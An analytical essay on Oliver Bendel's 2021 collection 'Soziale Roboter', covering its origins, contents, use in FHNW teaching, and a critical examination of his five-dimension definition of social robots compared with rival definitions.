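# Oliver Bendel's "Soziale Roboter" (2021) and his five-dimension definition of social robots

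## What is the book, and how is it used in teaching?

Oliver Bendel's *Soziale Roboter* (2021) is a German-language collection of 29 chapters on social robots, which are robots that deal directly with people or animals. Springer Gabler, an imprint of Springer, published the book, and its subtitle describes it as covering foundations from engineering, economics, philosophy, psychology and sociology. Topics include robot voices, trust, care homes, sex robots and science fiction. In the opening chapter, Bendel proposes defining social robots by five dimensions.

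According to *Scientist*, the biography on his website, Bendel was born in Ulm in 1968, studied philosophy, German philology and information science at the University of Konstanz, and took a doctorate at the University of St. Gallen with a thesis on human-like software agents. His doctorate is in information systems, as is his chair at the School of Business of FHNW, the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland, according to the author's note to Bendel (2019), *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht*. He is spending the year from September 2026 as a visiting scholar in Potsdam (*Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*).

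### The basic terms

Bendel starts from a broad notion of the robot as a *sensorimotor machine*, which senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. This is wider than the definition in a guideline of the VDI, the Association of German Engineers, which Decker (2022) quotes in *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*. The guideline defines a robot as a freely reprogrammable manipulator with at least three independent axes, which moves materials, parts or tools along programmed, variable paths. That definition fits a welding arm in a car plant but fits a robot seal for dementia patients rather poorly.

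*Service robots* do tasks for people outside industrial production, such as carrying, guiding or cleaning. Decker cites figures from the International Federation of Robotics showing that in 2019 companies installed 373,240 new industrial robots, while private buyers bought 23.2 million service and household robots, including vacuum cleaners.

The classic industrial robot works in a cage, so it can weld sheet metal at full speed without endangering anyone. A *cobot*, or collaborative robot, works outside the cage and shares a task with a worker. One way to make this safe is to control the robot so that it gives way when it meets resistance, like a spring with a damper. Decker, following the roboticist Alin Albu-Schäffer, considers this a decisive quality for real cooperation between people and machines.

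Bendel defines a *social robot* as a sensorimotor machine made for dealing with humans or animals. Many social robots are service robots that turn towards living beings, he writes, and some are industrial robots that come unusually close to people. Paul, a robot that tells visitors to Swiss shopping malls what is on offer, is a good example of how fluid the categories are. It is essentially a Care-O-bot without the arms, a model that a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany intended for care homes and hospitals, among other places, but that did not catch on there. Bendel also separates *hardware robots*, which have a body, from *software robots*, such as chatbots and voice assistants, and on a broad definition he counts some software robots as social robots.

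*Machine ethics* is the field that studies and builds machines whose behaviour follows moral rules. Bendel counts it, like social robotics, among the more technical disciplines because both develop technical systems, whereas he considers information ethics a philosophical discipline with a technical object. His chapter includes two prototypes from machine ethics. LADYBIRD is a robot vacuum cleaner meant to recognise ladybirds and spare them. HAPPY HEDGEHOG is a lawnmower that uses a thermal camera and machine learning to stop in time when a hedgehog is near. Neither machine weighs up reasons, and Decker remarks that the vacuum cleaner's simple kind of moral "deciding" needs no elaborate programming.

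### How the book came about

In his foreword, dated 15 April 2021, Bendel recalls working at St. Gallen around the turn of the millennium on software agents with human features for use in learning, among them Steve, Adele and AutoTutor. He thinks some of them would count as social robots under his later definition, which includes virtual robots as well as physical ones. He doesn't claim to have been early; some of those projects had begun in the early 1990s.

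Several conferences on machine ethics and robot ethics followed in the mid-2010s. At one of them, at Stanford University, a representative of the French company Aldebaran joined by video link. Aldebaran made NAO, a small humanoid robot that can walk and dance, and Pepper, a larger one on wheels with a touchscreen. The representative was worried because, he said, children in Japan who were repeatedly alone with Pepper were imitating its voice, way of speaking and gestures. Bendel includes this striking story at the front of the book, but only as an anecdote.

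Three of Bendel's earlier books led up to *Soziale Roboter*. *Pflegeroboter* (2018), an open-access collection on care robots, grew out of a meeting near Heidelberg that he directed in 2017 for the Daimler and Benz Foundation. Two years after publication, the book and its individual chapters had been downloaded more than 250,000 times in total, which surprised him. *Handbuch Maschinenethik* (2019), a handbook of machine ethics, took several years and dealt with social robots among other machines. *Maschinenliebe* (2020) covered sex robots, which Bendel regards as social robots "par excellence". Having covered care and sexuality, he felt ready to move from particular kinds of social robot to the general subject.

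Bendel wrote to the leading German-speaking specialists before *Maschinenliebe* was on the market. Most accepted, and half a year later he had all the chapters. He asked for a foundational work that presents international research, but he also wanted every author to have room for their own projects. For example, Chapter 18, on robot hugs, by Leonie Stocker, Ümmühan Korucu and Bendel, includes an online survey of almost 300 people that the School of Business ran in 2020, according to the abstract in FHNW's publication list *Bendel, Oliver*.

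The same list includes a second large project from 2021, the TA-SWISS study, a Swiss technology assessment of social robots, empathy and emotions. Bendel and four other contributors to the book (Jeanne Kreis, Hartmut Schulze, Alexandra Tanner and Andreas Urech) helped write it. The collection gathers specialists from across the German-speaking countries, but part of it comes from colleagues who were working together on closely related questions that year.

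### Contents and status

The chapters fall into five parts of very uneven length.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations, basic terms and basic questions | 1–5 | the five dimensions; social robotics and society; "friends for sale"; acceptance and marketability; technology assessment |
| II. Social robotics and other disciplines | 6–10 | artificial intelligence; "integrative social robotics"; morality; robot psychology; artificial consciousness |
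| III. Design, interaction and communication | 11–20 | human-like, animal-like and thing-like shapes; attitudes; early artificial companions; voice and language; nonverbal behaviour; trust; empathy and emotion; hugs; "Come on, try a bit harder!"; robot systems in production, care and everyday life |
| IV. Fields of application | 21–27 | public space; therapy; care; sexuality; education; "That suits you well!"; "NAO meets Pluto" |
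| V. The future of social robots | 28–29 | science fiction; "Androids shouldn't be Slaves" |

Parts III and IV account for 17 of the 29 chapters, so despite the word "foundations" in the subtitle, most of the book is about how and where people and robots interact. Bendel wrote chapters 1, 8, 26 and 27 alone and chapter 18 with others. The other authors include the philosopher Johanna Seibt, the psychologist Friederike Eyssel and the technology assessor Armin Grunwald. The subtitle also mentions economics, but only two chapter titles, the ones on friends for sale and on marketability, concern buying and selling. FHNW's catalogue nevertheless lists the whole book under economics.

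That catalogue lists Bendel's *Soziale Roboter* as an edited collection, "not peer-reviewed" and closed access. Another stored version of the record gives the type of review as "Lectoring (ex ante)", meaning that an editor checked the text before publication. A journal article normally gets more scrutiny than this, from independent specialists. The lighter review matters little for a survey of other people's findings, which a reader can look up, but it matters more where a chapter proposes something new, as Bendel's first chapter does. One chapter, Andreas Bischof's chapter 2 on how social robotics as a science relates to society, is free to read under a Creative Commons licence.

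The book came out at the end of 2021, according to *Queering Sex Robots*, an entry on Bendel's website. It seems to have drawn no journal review. Decker's 2022 essay in the sociological review journal *Soziologische Revue* discusses three other German books on robots, from 2019 and 2020. The journal chose those books for him, so the omission of Bendel's book isn't a judgment of its quality. Decker mentions Bendel in passing, as an information systems scholar who turned to the philosophy of technology and now works on how robot ethics fits with machine ethics and on the programming of morality.

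### The companion glossary

Another book on the subject, *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* (Bendel, 2021), appeared on 23 September 2021, slightly before the collection. It explains well over 300 terms in alphabetical order on 284 pages. The publisher's blurb recommends it to anyone who wants a quick way into the field, especially readers interested in ethics and in how people and machines work together. Bendel aims a little higher, writing that readers should afterwards be able to follow the debate in social robotics or even join in.

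Bendel had been writing dictionaries and glossaries for more than 20 years. For this book, he reworked material from them, from his entries in the business encyclopedia *Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon* and from his websites. The book's entries explain specific robots, such as Sony's robot dog AIBO, and general ideas such as acceptance, adaptivity and anthropomorphism. Some, like the one on agile companies, are only loosely related to robots.

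Bendel concedes in the foreword that a single author can hardly cover so wide a field, but he sees an advantage in a consistent text written from technical, economic and ethical perspectives. Having one author also means that the glossary includes his opinions. In the entry "Agent", he explains that some robot ethicists think certain machines could be moral patients, beings to whom others can do moral wrong. He then argues against this view, saying that even highly developed systems do not feel or suffer and have no consciousness or will to live. A student who takes the entry for a neutral definition will adopt one side of an ongoing dispute. The collection is the better place to find other views because it has many authors.

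### Courses that use the book

The clearest case of the book's use in teaching is Bendel's own elective module at the FHNW School of Business, "Social robots from a technical, economic and ethical perspective", whose title is nearly the same as the glossary's subtitle. The school has offered the module since 2021. *The Next Social Robots Module*, about the April 2025 edition, and *Social Robots at Campus Brugg-Windisch*, about the February 2026 edition, both list *Soziale Roboter* and *300 Keywords* as the module's basic works.

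*Students Get Excited about Social Robots* (2023) describes a three-day course held in February 2023 for about 30 students of business administration, business informatics and international management. Bendel taught the basics of robotics and social robotics and touched on service robots and ethics, with NAO, Pepper and several smaller robots in the room. Guest speakers talked about a care robot project and about bar robots in Switzerland, and at the end the students worked in groups to design their own social robots. The collection has 29 chapters, the last of which begins on page 557. That is too much to read in three days, so the course probably uses it as a reference for particular topics.

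The book now has competition from a chatbot, Social Robotics Girl. Bendel built it in November 2023 with OpenAI's tool for custom versions of ChatGPT and gave it a collection of his articles. According to *Talking with Social Robotics Girl*, it can reproduce his definition and classify robots by the five dimensions. In the February 2024 module, he repeatedly had it explain something and then added to the explanation. The students also used it in their group work, and *Elective Module "Social Robots"* (2024) lists as a benefit that they no longer had to search for the right passages in the texts. But this also gives them one less reason to open the book, and a chatbot given only Bendel's articles is a poor substitute for the chapters by other authors.

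The second course, described in FHNW's *Me, Myself & Robots* (2021), is an elective in the master's programme in applied psychology, worth 3 credits, or 90 hours of work. The collection is one of five titles on the reading list, which also includes an introduction to human-robot interaction by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues and a book on digital humanism by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. Reading counts for more here than in the business module. Only 24 of the 90 hours are classes, and the whole grade depends on a literature search and synthesis that each student does alone.

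The module description is dated 30 June 2021, months before the book came out. Whoever compiled the list must have known the book was coming, which is easily explained by the fact that Alexandra Tanner and Hartmut Schulze, who are responsible for the module, co-wrote chapter 17 on empathy and emotion. The module covers emotional communication between people and robots. The evidence that the book is used in teaching is thin, because both courses are at FHNW and contributors to the book run them.

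The collection also covers robots as teaching aids, in a chapter on social robots in education by Sabine Seufert, Josef Guggemos and Stefan Sonderegger (chapter 25). In the first chapter, Bendel gives the simple example of Cozmo, a toy with animated eyes that is the size of a small model vehicle. He also calls it a didactic tool because children and students can program it.

*Pepper as a Learning Partner in a Children's Hospital* (Zarubica and Bendel, 2024) describes a later project, a game for children with diabetes that runs on Pepper's touchscreen. The children estimate the carbohydrates in foods and meals or answer questions about their illness, and Pepper responds to each answer with words and gestures. The test subjects liked the game a great deal, but that does not show that anyone learned to count carbohydrates better. *Alpha Mini as a Learning Partner in the Classroom* starts from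 the problem that ordinary schools can hardly afford a NAO or a Pepper.

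## How do the five dimensions define a social robot?

Bendel's definition has a short part and a long part. The short part defines a social robot by its intended purpose, as a sensorimotor machine made for dealing with humans or animals. It first appeared in 2020 in an entry he wrote for the *Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon*. The long part consists of five dimensions that a reader can check on the machine itself: interaction with living beings, communication with them, proximity to them, representation of their features, and benefit for them. In the opening chapter of *Soziale Roboter*, Bendel works through these dimensions for humans and then for animals.

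A diagram from 2020 has benefit in the centre and the other four dimensions around it. The outer four describe the robot's essential properties, and Bendel sees benefit as holding them together and guiding them. In *Grundlagen zu sozialen Robotern und zu Emotionen und Empathie*, a chapter of the TA-SWISS study, Bendel and Kreis reprint the diagram and also treat benefit as the overarching dimension. Bendel likes the figure because it is easy to remember, but he admits that symmetrical diagrams make things look equal when they may not be, which he blames partly on drawing software. He suspects that representation could matter more than the other dimensions.

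### Interaction

Bendel defines interaction as a relation in which machine and human perceive and observe each other, act and react. A caged industrial arm hardly interacts with the people in the factory. A cobot and a worker do interact, because they work on the same component, pass each other things and make room for one another. Pepper interacts with a visitor when it shows them something or leads the way. Bendel also uses "social interaction" in a narrower sense, which covers care, hugs, sex and greetings such as a high five. Even well-known models can be weak at this kind of interaction. Bendel notes that Pepper is poor at physical action, whereas Lio, a mobile care robot with one arm, can pick things up and hand them over.

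With animals, interaction mostly means coexistence. The vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD and the lawnmower HAPPY HEDGEHOG are meant to interact simply by stopping. Other machines might drive the animal away and alert the user. Bendel points out the apparent paradox that social interaction can consist of avoiding contact. This fits his own description only loosely, because a ladybird probably doesn't observe the vacuum cleaner that spares it. The vacuum cleaner still adjusts its behaviour to a living being, unlike a welding arm that repeats the same movements whoever is in the hall.

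### Communication

Communication is closely tied to interaction, but it is a separate dimension because a worker and a cobot can share a task for a whole shift without exchanging a word. It mainly involves natural language, along with facial expressions and gestures. Pepper talks and gestures, people can also type on its touchscreen, and its owners can add further abilities through the cloud. The toy robot Cozmo can learn to recognise a person and say the name that the user has typed into an app. Bendel considers addressing people individually in this way fundamental to building a relationship. Tests with Lio found that using dialect can also help.

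Researchers know far less about animal languages than about human ones, so a robot that addresses an animal is usually limited to simple expressions or short sequences of animal sounds. Pets are easier to address because some respond to human words. Bendel cites a Yale test in which, he writes, researchers had a loudspeaker and a NAO robot tell "a dog" to sit. *Dog Sit! Domestic Dogs (Canis familiaris) Follow a Robot's Sit Commands* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) actually reports on 34 dogs, 17 with the robot and 17 with the loudspeaker.

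Each dog came with its owner. The robot or loudspeaker first said the dog's name in the middle of a sentence. The number of dogs looking at the robot rose from one just before this to eight just afterwards, while the number looking at the loudspeaker stayed at three. The robot or loudspeaker then chatted with the owner for about five minutes, so that the dog could get used to it, and offered the dog food. Finally, it told the dog to sit. The researchers scored each dog's obedience as the share of commands after which it sat or lay down within five seconds. The average score was 0.62 with the robot and 0.13 with the loudspeaker. Encouragement from the owner made almost no difference to the scores with the robot.

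The gap is large, but the two groups differed in more than the presence of a robot body. NAO held a treat between its fingers while it gave the command, and dropped the treat if the dog sat. The dogs in the other group saw no food at this stage. Qin and colleagues reply that the dogs obeyed the robot more often even on the first command, before they had been rewarded for obeying. They also cite an earlier study in which dogs ignored a loudspeaker despite food rewards. Neither reply is conclusive, since the treat was already in view at the first command, and the earlier study had only four dogs, one of which did follow the loudspeaker. NAO was also remote-controlled and spoke with a recorded human voice. Even so, Bendel needs only the modest point that a robot can get a message across to an animal, and the test supports that well enough.

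### Proximity

Bendel's dimension of proximity places a social robot close to a person. He contrasts this with machines that explore caves or other planets for people who stay somewhere safe. A social robot brushes against people, hands them things or shares a room with them, which raises questions of safety and of who gets which space. It should speak up from across the room and lower its voice nearby, down to a whisper in private situations. Proximity also lets people walk around the robot and inspect it, so a machine that is convincing from a distance can look obviously artificial up close. The extreme case of proximity is intimacy with a sex robot such as Harmony.

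Space is a more pressing issue for animals because roads, railways and machines have taken over so much of their habitat in the last two or three hundred years. Bendel would count a self-driving car or a farm machine as a social robot if it detects animals and keeps them from harm, provided that some interaction or communication takes place close by. He grants that this may seem unusual. The household case is simpler because a robot must be near a cat to feed or entertain it. In the wild, a machine can often get close to animals without disturbing them as a human would, and some animals have responded with caring behaviour or attempts to mate.

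### Representation

The "living beings" in the definition are the robot's models in the representation dimension and those it deals with in the other four. Paro, for example, copies an animal but deals with people, mainly people with dementia. It can replace or supplement therapy with real animals.

Paro is modelled on a baby harp seal rather than a more familiar animal such as a cat or dog. Bendel explains that robot cats and dogs work less well because people know exactly what the real animals are like, so the robots convince hardly anyone, even in advanced dementia. Almost nobody has spent time with a baby harp seal, so almost nobody can compare Paro with a real one. The explanation is plausible, but Bendel cites no study for it. He adds that Paro doesn't have to fool anyone for long to be convincing, as long as people willingly play along, whether or not they are aware of doing so.

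Social robots most often copy human features, including eyes, a mouth, arms, legs, speech, behaviour and displays of emotion. Few have fully working legs like NAO's. Most roll on wheels, and their designers like to draw attention to the upper body instead. Copying human features can backfire through the uncanny valley effect, the unease that an almost human figure can cause.

A robot for animals may need to look trustworthy to them and perhaps smell right, for instance from animal secretions on its artificial fur. Bendel refers here to experiments with dogs and the robot dog AIBO. Qin and colleagues, who summarise these experiments, report that the dogs reacted to AIBO as if to another dog, but only for a few seconds. They also describe a test in which 57.1% of the dogs took food from a NAO that moved mechanically, while none took it from a NAO that walked, waved and talked in a human way.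 Those encounters lasted only three minutes, with little help from the owners, so they don't contradict the Yale result. But they suggest that animals don't always respond better to a robot that copies a living being more closely.

Nor is a copy enough by itself. In *300 Keywords*, Bendel writes that an animal-shaped robot is not necessarily a social robot.

### Benefit

A social robot must be useful, usually for a particular task in care, therapy, the household or a shopping mall. Bendel sees every social robot as a specialist. Entertainment also counts as a benefit and can be combined with others, as in the programmable Cozmo. Sometimes the robot helps people interact with each other. Care home residents talk about Paro as well as to it, and relatives or doctors can appear on a robot's screen. Bendel ultimately locates the benefit in the social itself, which robots copy, connect or replace.

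Benefit for animals can mean food, exercise, variety or protection from harm. But Bendel says it would sometimes make more sense for a human to look after the animals, or for the animals to keep each other company. For wild animals, it might be best if people withdrew altogether and lived in reserves of their own. A robot could then watch the animal populations from a safe distance and step in if a species was in danger. Bendel notes that such a robot, however useful, would stay in the background and so wouldn't cover all five dimensions.

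The benefit dimension gives the other four a purpose, but it excludes very little because hardly anyone builds a useless robot. It also doesn't specify who should benefit. Bendel and Kreis list nine purposes that a robot's displays of emotion can serve. These displays may help users feel better or learn faster, but a company can also use them to steer and manipulate its customers. For example, a shop benefits when its robot's smile persuades someone to buy something unnecessary.

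### From labelled robots to a decision rule

Bendel found the dimensions by comparing numerous robots that manufacturers, the media or researchers call social and looking for what they had in common. He concedes that parts of this procedure are open to objection. He tried to keep the dimensions fairly abstract so that they would not just describe the models on sale at the time.

He has two groups of users in mind. Developers can go through the diagram to check whether they have given every aspect enough thought, and researchers can use it to decide whether a particular robot is a social one. For the researchers he offers a rule:

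- If no dimension is present, the machine is certainly not a social robot.
- If only one is missing, one has to look more closely and perhaps weigh things up. The missing dimension may not be essential, or another may be so strong that it compensates.

That leaves out robots that cover some of the dimensions but not all five. Bendel asks whether the five dimensions might fit all robots and answers that they don't, because most types of robot cover only two or three. This suggests that two or three are normally too few, and that the difficult cases begin at about four.

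The table applies the rule to four machines. One of them, the simple transport robot Relay, appears in two versions. "(B)" marks Bendel's own judgments. The other entries follow from his descriptions of the dimensions and the machines, but he doesn't state them explicitly.

| Machine | Interaction | Communication | Proximity | Representation | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged industrial arm | hardly any (B) | no | no | hardly any, apart from the jointed arm (B) | yes | not social (B) |
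| Cobot | yes (B) | depends on its controls | yes (B) | hardly any | yes | debatable (B) |
| Relay without eyes and sounds | limited | hardly any | yes | no | yes | service robot, not yet social (B, by implication) |
| Relay with eyes and sounds | more, as people help it | simple | yes | yes | yes | can count as social (B) |
| Paro | yes | yes, without speech | yes | yes, a baby seal (B) | yes (B) | social (B) |

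The caged arm is clearly not a social robot, because it has almost none of the dimensions other than benefit. The rule doesn't quite explain this exclusion, since the arm is useful to its owner and therefore doesn't score zero. If benefit is read this broadly, no useful robot ever will.

The cobot clearly has three of the dimensions and possibly a fourth. Bendel says the status of cobots is very debatable, though they are at least made for proximity to people. If they also get simple, intuitive ways to interact and communicate, they move closer to social robots in the narrower sense. But in the 2020 entry, which he paraphrases earlier in the chapter, he lists cobots among the social robots without this reservation. He seems to have become less certain, or else the entry uses the term more loosely.

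Relay is the most instructive case because its job, carrying things, stays the same when social features are added. It gets two eyes on a display and some electronic noises, which are meant to make people accept it more readily. In practice, people then help it with tasks that are difficult for it, such as taking a lift. Bendel and Kreis explain this effect by noting that in nature only living beings have eyes. Eyes alone can therefore make a box on wheels seem alive, and the sounds strengthen the impression that people have to treat it socially.

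Bendel states this verdict more firmly in some places than in others. In the collection, service robots like Relay "can quickly become" social robots. In the glossary, Relay "gains qualities" of one, and in the chapter with Kreis "one could argue" that its eyes make it one. The cautious versions are easier to defend, but even they give representation a lot of weight, which fits Bendel's suspicion that it may count for more than the other dimensions. They also depart from the short definition. Relay was built to transport things, and eyes don't change that purpose, unless dealing with people along the way is part of the job.

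Paro meets all five conditions. It responds to its name, registers how often people stroke it and how well they treat it, and shows emotions through sounds and movements. It can't talk, so it would be a good example of a strong dimension making up for a weaker one, although Bendel doesn't use it as one.

### Why "living beings" and not "humans"

Bendel includes animals because the more highly developed ones have social relationships, as humans do. He writes that farmers largely ignore this, for instance when they separate calves from their mothers. He excludes plants because he sees hardly anything social in them. Some manufacturers already make robots specifically to entertain and exercise animals. Bendel considers the merits of this development debatable, but says the same of other uses of social robots.

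Bendel also wants to draw attention to a gap in research. People who work on animal ethics, veterinary medicine or animal protection rarely take an interest in technology, and computer scientists and roboticists rarely take an interest in animals. Fields such as animal-computer interaction could close this gap, but they have few representatives and little political support. Bendel hopes the diagram's wording will stimulate the imagination, though it doesn't oblige anyone to build robots for animals.

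Including animals makes the decision rule harder to apply. LADYBIRD has a form of interaction, works near insects and has a benefit, but it doesn't communicate with ladybirds or look like a living being. That makes three dimensions, about as many as Relay has without its eyes. By the rule, LADYBIRD should be an ordinary service robot. Yet Bendel is willing to call an animal-friendly car a social robot, though it meets no more of the dimensions than LADYBIRD does. He seems to apply a looser standard where animals are concerned. He returned to the question in a 2025 book chapter on encounters between robots and animals. According to *Abstracts*, the chapter also covers animal-friendly machines from machine ethics and discusses which of the robots it presents are social robots.

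Bendel's choice of words also goes against the demand, which he says is common, that robotics and AI put people at the centre. "Human-centred AI" was originally a rather technical idea and has since taken on social and moral overtones. Bendel thinks it sounds good but does more harm than good, because it restricts free research and continues the neglect of nature by states and economic systems over thousands of years. In the glossary entry on anthropocentrism, he also warns that human-centred thinking tends to overlook the interests of animals and the possibilities of machines.

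The complaint about animals is stronger than the one about research. Bendel gives no example of research that a human-centred principle has held back, and demanding that machines serve people needn't stop anyone from studying the machines. But an engineer who asks only what a lawnmower does for its owner has no reason to think about hedgehogs, while one who works through Bendel's dimensions will read the words "living beings" five times.

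## Does the definition hold up?

Bendel offers the five dimensions as a contribution to a discussion. He says they have weaknesses, like almost every definition, and he raises several of the objections himself. Some of his replies resolve the objections, but a few create problems elsewhere in the definition.

### Are social robots social?

Some sociologists, psychologists, theologians and philosophers object that social robots aren't social, just as moral machines aren't moral and artificial intelligence isn't intelligent. Bendel suspects these critics trust language too little. Someone who says "social robot" means that the machine copies or simulates social properties, not that it is as social as a person or an animal. He adds that every discipline has its own technical terms, which in young disciplines often start out as metaphors. An engineer who calls a machine autonomous may simply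 mean that it needs little help, while a philosopher thinks of a being that gives itself laws. In Bendel's view, a philosopher who complains about the engineer's usage is interfering in another discipline.

This answers the complaint about the word. The charge of trespassing is odd, though, because the book's subtitle lists philosophy, psychology and sociology among its foundations, and asking what "social" means there is part of a sociologist's job. Part of the objection also remains, because Bendel says that social robots can replace the social as well as copy it. Calling the term technical doesn't settle whether simulated company can substitute for real company.

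### The method and the diagram

Bendel derived the dimensions from robots that were already labelled "social", so the definition may just reproduce those labels. He grants that some models may be labelled wrongly, but thinks the large number of examples makes this less of a problem. A large number helps if the mistakes are scattered, but not if many labels are wrong for the same reason. For instance, he relied partly on manufacturers' labels, and manufacturers may call their robots "social" because the word helps sell them.

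Circularity does little harm if the aim is to record how people use a term, as a dictionary does. Bendel sometimes takes this approach, saying that someone must keep checking the definition against reality, or rather against usage, which may change. But a definition meant to test which robots are social must sometimes contradict the label. Still, Bendel has at least produced a definition that others can test, and the alternative may be no definition at all. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, reports that many researchers hesitate to define even "robot" because so many different things are called robots.

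Bendel concedes that the dimensions overlap. He says this makes his text repetitive but also shows how one feature leads to another and how a social robot emerges from all five dimensions together. That is a fair defence of overlap in a description, but it doesn't help his decision rule, which counts dimensions. A robot could satisfy most of them with one or two features. A hug, for example, is a form of interaction, requires proximity, and needs arms, which count as representation.

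Bendel also concedes that the dimensions have unequal weight. He trusts readers to treat the diagram as a starting point, and they may merge, drop or add dimensions if they give good reasons. But he proposes no weights, so two careful people can disagree about a borderline robot without either making a mistake.

### Benefit and dependability

Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, sort their seven dimensions by what they describe. Appearance, social capabilities, and autonomy and intelligence relate to the robot. Proximity and temporal profile (how long and how often people deal with the robot) relate to the interaction. The robot's role towards people and its purpose relate to the context.

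In this scheme, Bendel's dimension of representation would describe the robot, while interaction, communication and proximity would describe the encounter. Benefit would belong to the context, because it concerns what people use the robot for. Baraka and colleagues warn against defining robots solely by purpose, which they compare to defining people by their profession. Baxter, for example, is usually considered a cobot, but it has also assisted blind people and been used in education. Baraka and colleagues therefore prefer the term "robots for therapy" to "therapeutic robots".

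The warning only partly applies to Bendel, who requires some benefit without saying which. But benefit probably has nothing to do with whether a robot is social. A Paro that no longer calms anyone has stopped working, but it is still a social robot. Bendel even allows the robot itself to be the one that benefits, for example by gaining data it can process, though he thinks hardly anyone would build a social robot just for that.

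His discussion of dependability points the same way. He considers it as a sixth dimension and describes it as keeping promises and meeting expectations over a period of time. Software and materials can be dependable as well as people. It matters especially in social robots, he writes, because they raise expectations in a way that other machines don't. He declines to add it for two reasons:

- Undependable social robots are conceivable. They might even be useful in research, or in practice to cure people of blind trust in technology.
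- Making dependability part of the definition might restrict the freedom that research and development need.

The second reason is weak, because a definition doesn't forbid anyone to build anything, and Bendel says that his proposal neither prescribes nor prohibits. The first reason is right, because an undependable social robot may be bad at its job but is still a social robot. The same argument counts against benefit, however, since a social robot can also be useless. Benefit works better as a question for developers than as a condition for being a social robot.

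Bendel also asks whether machines might one day reproduce, perhaps from a building plan in artificial DNA, and whether reproduction should then become another dimension. He reasons that reproduction is fundamental for social beings. But many social beings never reproduce and are considered no less social.

### How much does the definition let in?

Bendel goes through the dimensions again to show that chatbots and voice assistants can fit them, though he first has to relax the idea of a sensorimotor machine. He also mostly leaves animals aside, because to them a voice assistant is little different from any other loudspeaker, and a chatbot normally communicates in text.

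Interaction is possible up to a point. Chatbots open websites on request, voice assistants operate televisions and household devices, and some chatbots have an avatar, an on-screen figure that accompanies the answers with facial expressions and gestures. These programs are strongest at communication. On proximity, Bendel argues that users must type into a text field or speak from not too far away. Amazon's Alexa can hear someone across a whole flat, which he still regards as proximity, though he notes that such programs often run partly on distant servers. Representation comes from the avatar's face or body and from the human voice. The voice is usually that of a woman or girl, which has drawn some criticism. Software and hardware robots are most alike in benefit, since both take over tasks and can offer psychological help. Bendel adds that this benefit is often greatest when the voice assistant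 is built into a robot body and controls it.

Most of this is easy to accept, but the argument about proximity isn't. The user is close to a keyboard or a microphone, but so is someone filling in a spreadsheet, and a chatbot isn't physically near anyone. Without proximity, software robots have four dimensions at best, and they also lack the body that the short definition starts with. Bendel concludes that one can see them as social robots or exclude them. Excluding them would be clearer. A voice assistant inside a robot would then be part of a social robot, but the same program on a phone would not be a social robot.

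In the foreword, Bendel finds combat robots hard to classify but says they could well fall under the definition, at least if one imagines their future functions. They might draw opponents into conversation to find out where they stand and, if in a good mood, stun them instead of killing them. The tone is playful, but the classification follows from the definition, since such a machine would talk, come close, perhaps look like a soldier, and benefit the army that sent it. Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn (2002), in *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots*, note that most research had concentrated on "benign" social behaviour, with robots as assistants, companions or pets. Bendel does not require social behaviour to be benign, and he is probably right not to, since people who deceive others are also social beings.

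The animal-friendly car is harder to defend as a social robot. Its makers build it to transport people, and braking for a deer is a safety feature. If that makes a car a social robot, braking for a pedestrian does too, and every self-driving car qualifies.

### Rival definitions

Several older definitions are much stricter. Dautenhahn and Billard's definition, which Fong and colleagues quote, describes social robots as embodied agents in a mixed society of robots or humans. They recognise each other, interact socially, interpret the world through their own experience, and explicitly communicate with and learn from each other.

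The background is a distinction between anonymous and individualised societies. In an anonymous society, such as an ant colony, it doesn't matter which individual does what, and engineers have copied this in swarms of simple robots. Many mammals form individualised societies, in which members have relationships with particular others. In the late 1940s, two robot tortoises seemed to dance around each other because both had headlamps and were attracted to light, but neither recognised the other. Dautenhahn and Billard's conditions would exclude them.

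Paro is clearly a social robot under Bendel's definition, but it only partly meets this one. It belongs to a group in a care home, communicates through sounds and movements, and keeps a record of how people have treated it, which might count as a simple history. However, nothing in Bendel's description suggests that Paro can tell one resident from another, and "learning from each other" overstates what happens between them, so a strict reading excludes it. Bendel's definition is more useful to a care home that wants to know whether residents will respond to the robot, while the stricter one is more useful to a researcher studying relationships, because a robot that can't recognise anyone can hardly have a relationship with a particular person.

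Bendel finds some of these definitions too demanding. He quotes Breazeal, by way of a summary by Hegel and colleagues, as requiring a "sociable" robot to understand people and itself in social terms and to go on learning throughout its life. But this is only the top level of her scheme. Fong and colleagues list four classes:

- Socially evocative robots rely on the human tendency to see human qualities in things.
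- Robots with a social interface use human-like cues, but with little understanding behind them.
- Socially receptive robots are passive but can learn from people, for instance by imitation.
- Sociable robots approach people on their own initiative to satisfy internal social aims.

Paro fits at least Breazeal's first class, socially evocative robots, so her scheme is less exclusive than the passage in Bendel's chapter suggests. It also records something that his five dimensions miss. Baraka and colleagues place socially evocative robots on two axes, the depth of a robot's social understanding and how socially able people think it is. These robots have the least social understanding, but people consider them rather able. Bendel's representation dimension mostly captures the impression a robot makes.

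Darling's definition (2016) requires social cues, adaptive learning and the imitation of emotional states. Bendel objects that the learning condition would exclude some models. The circularity problem recurs here, because the objection holds only if those models already count as social robots.

At the other extreme, Baraka and colleagues require only one or more of six abilities, the first being communication in language or by other means such as lights, movements or sound, so a transport robot that beeps at people might qualify. They say they take this from Fong and colleagues, whose list of characteristics doesn't contain the words "one or more". Their seven dimensions come afterwards and describe robots without determining which ones count as social. One of these, the temporal profile, would be a useful addition to Bendel's five, which don't distinguish a two-minute encounter with Paul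 in a shopping mall from years with a robot at home.

The TA-SWISS study defines social robots more narrowly, and an advisory group helped decide which of their functions it should focus on. In the shortened version that Bendel and Kreis give, a social robot is a sensorimotor machine with a particular purpose. It interacts with a person from a defined target group and imitates a living being and its behaviour, in order to trigger certain thoughts, feelings and actions in that person. Paro easily meets this definition, but a robot that entertains a dog does not, however well it covers the five dimensions, because it does not interact with a person. The narrower wording suits a study of empathy and emotions, and it makes explicit that someone wants to influence the user.

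The same chapter uses the five dimensions repeatedly, for example to sort the ways robots show emotions, but Bendel and Kreis say that the dimensions are not an alternative definition. They work better for sorting than as a definition, and this use matches the subtitle of Bendel's chapter in the collection, which describes the chapter as an attempt at a systematisation.

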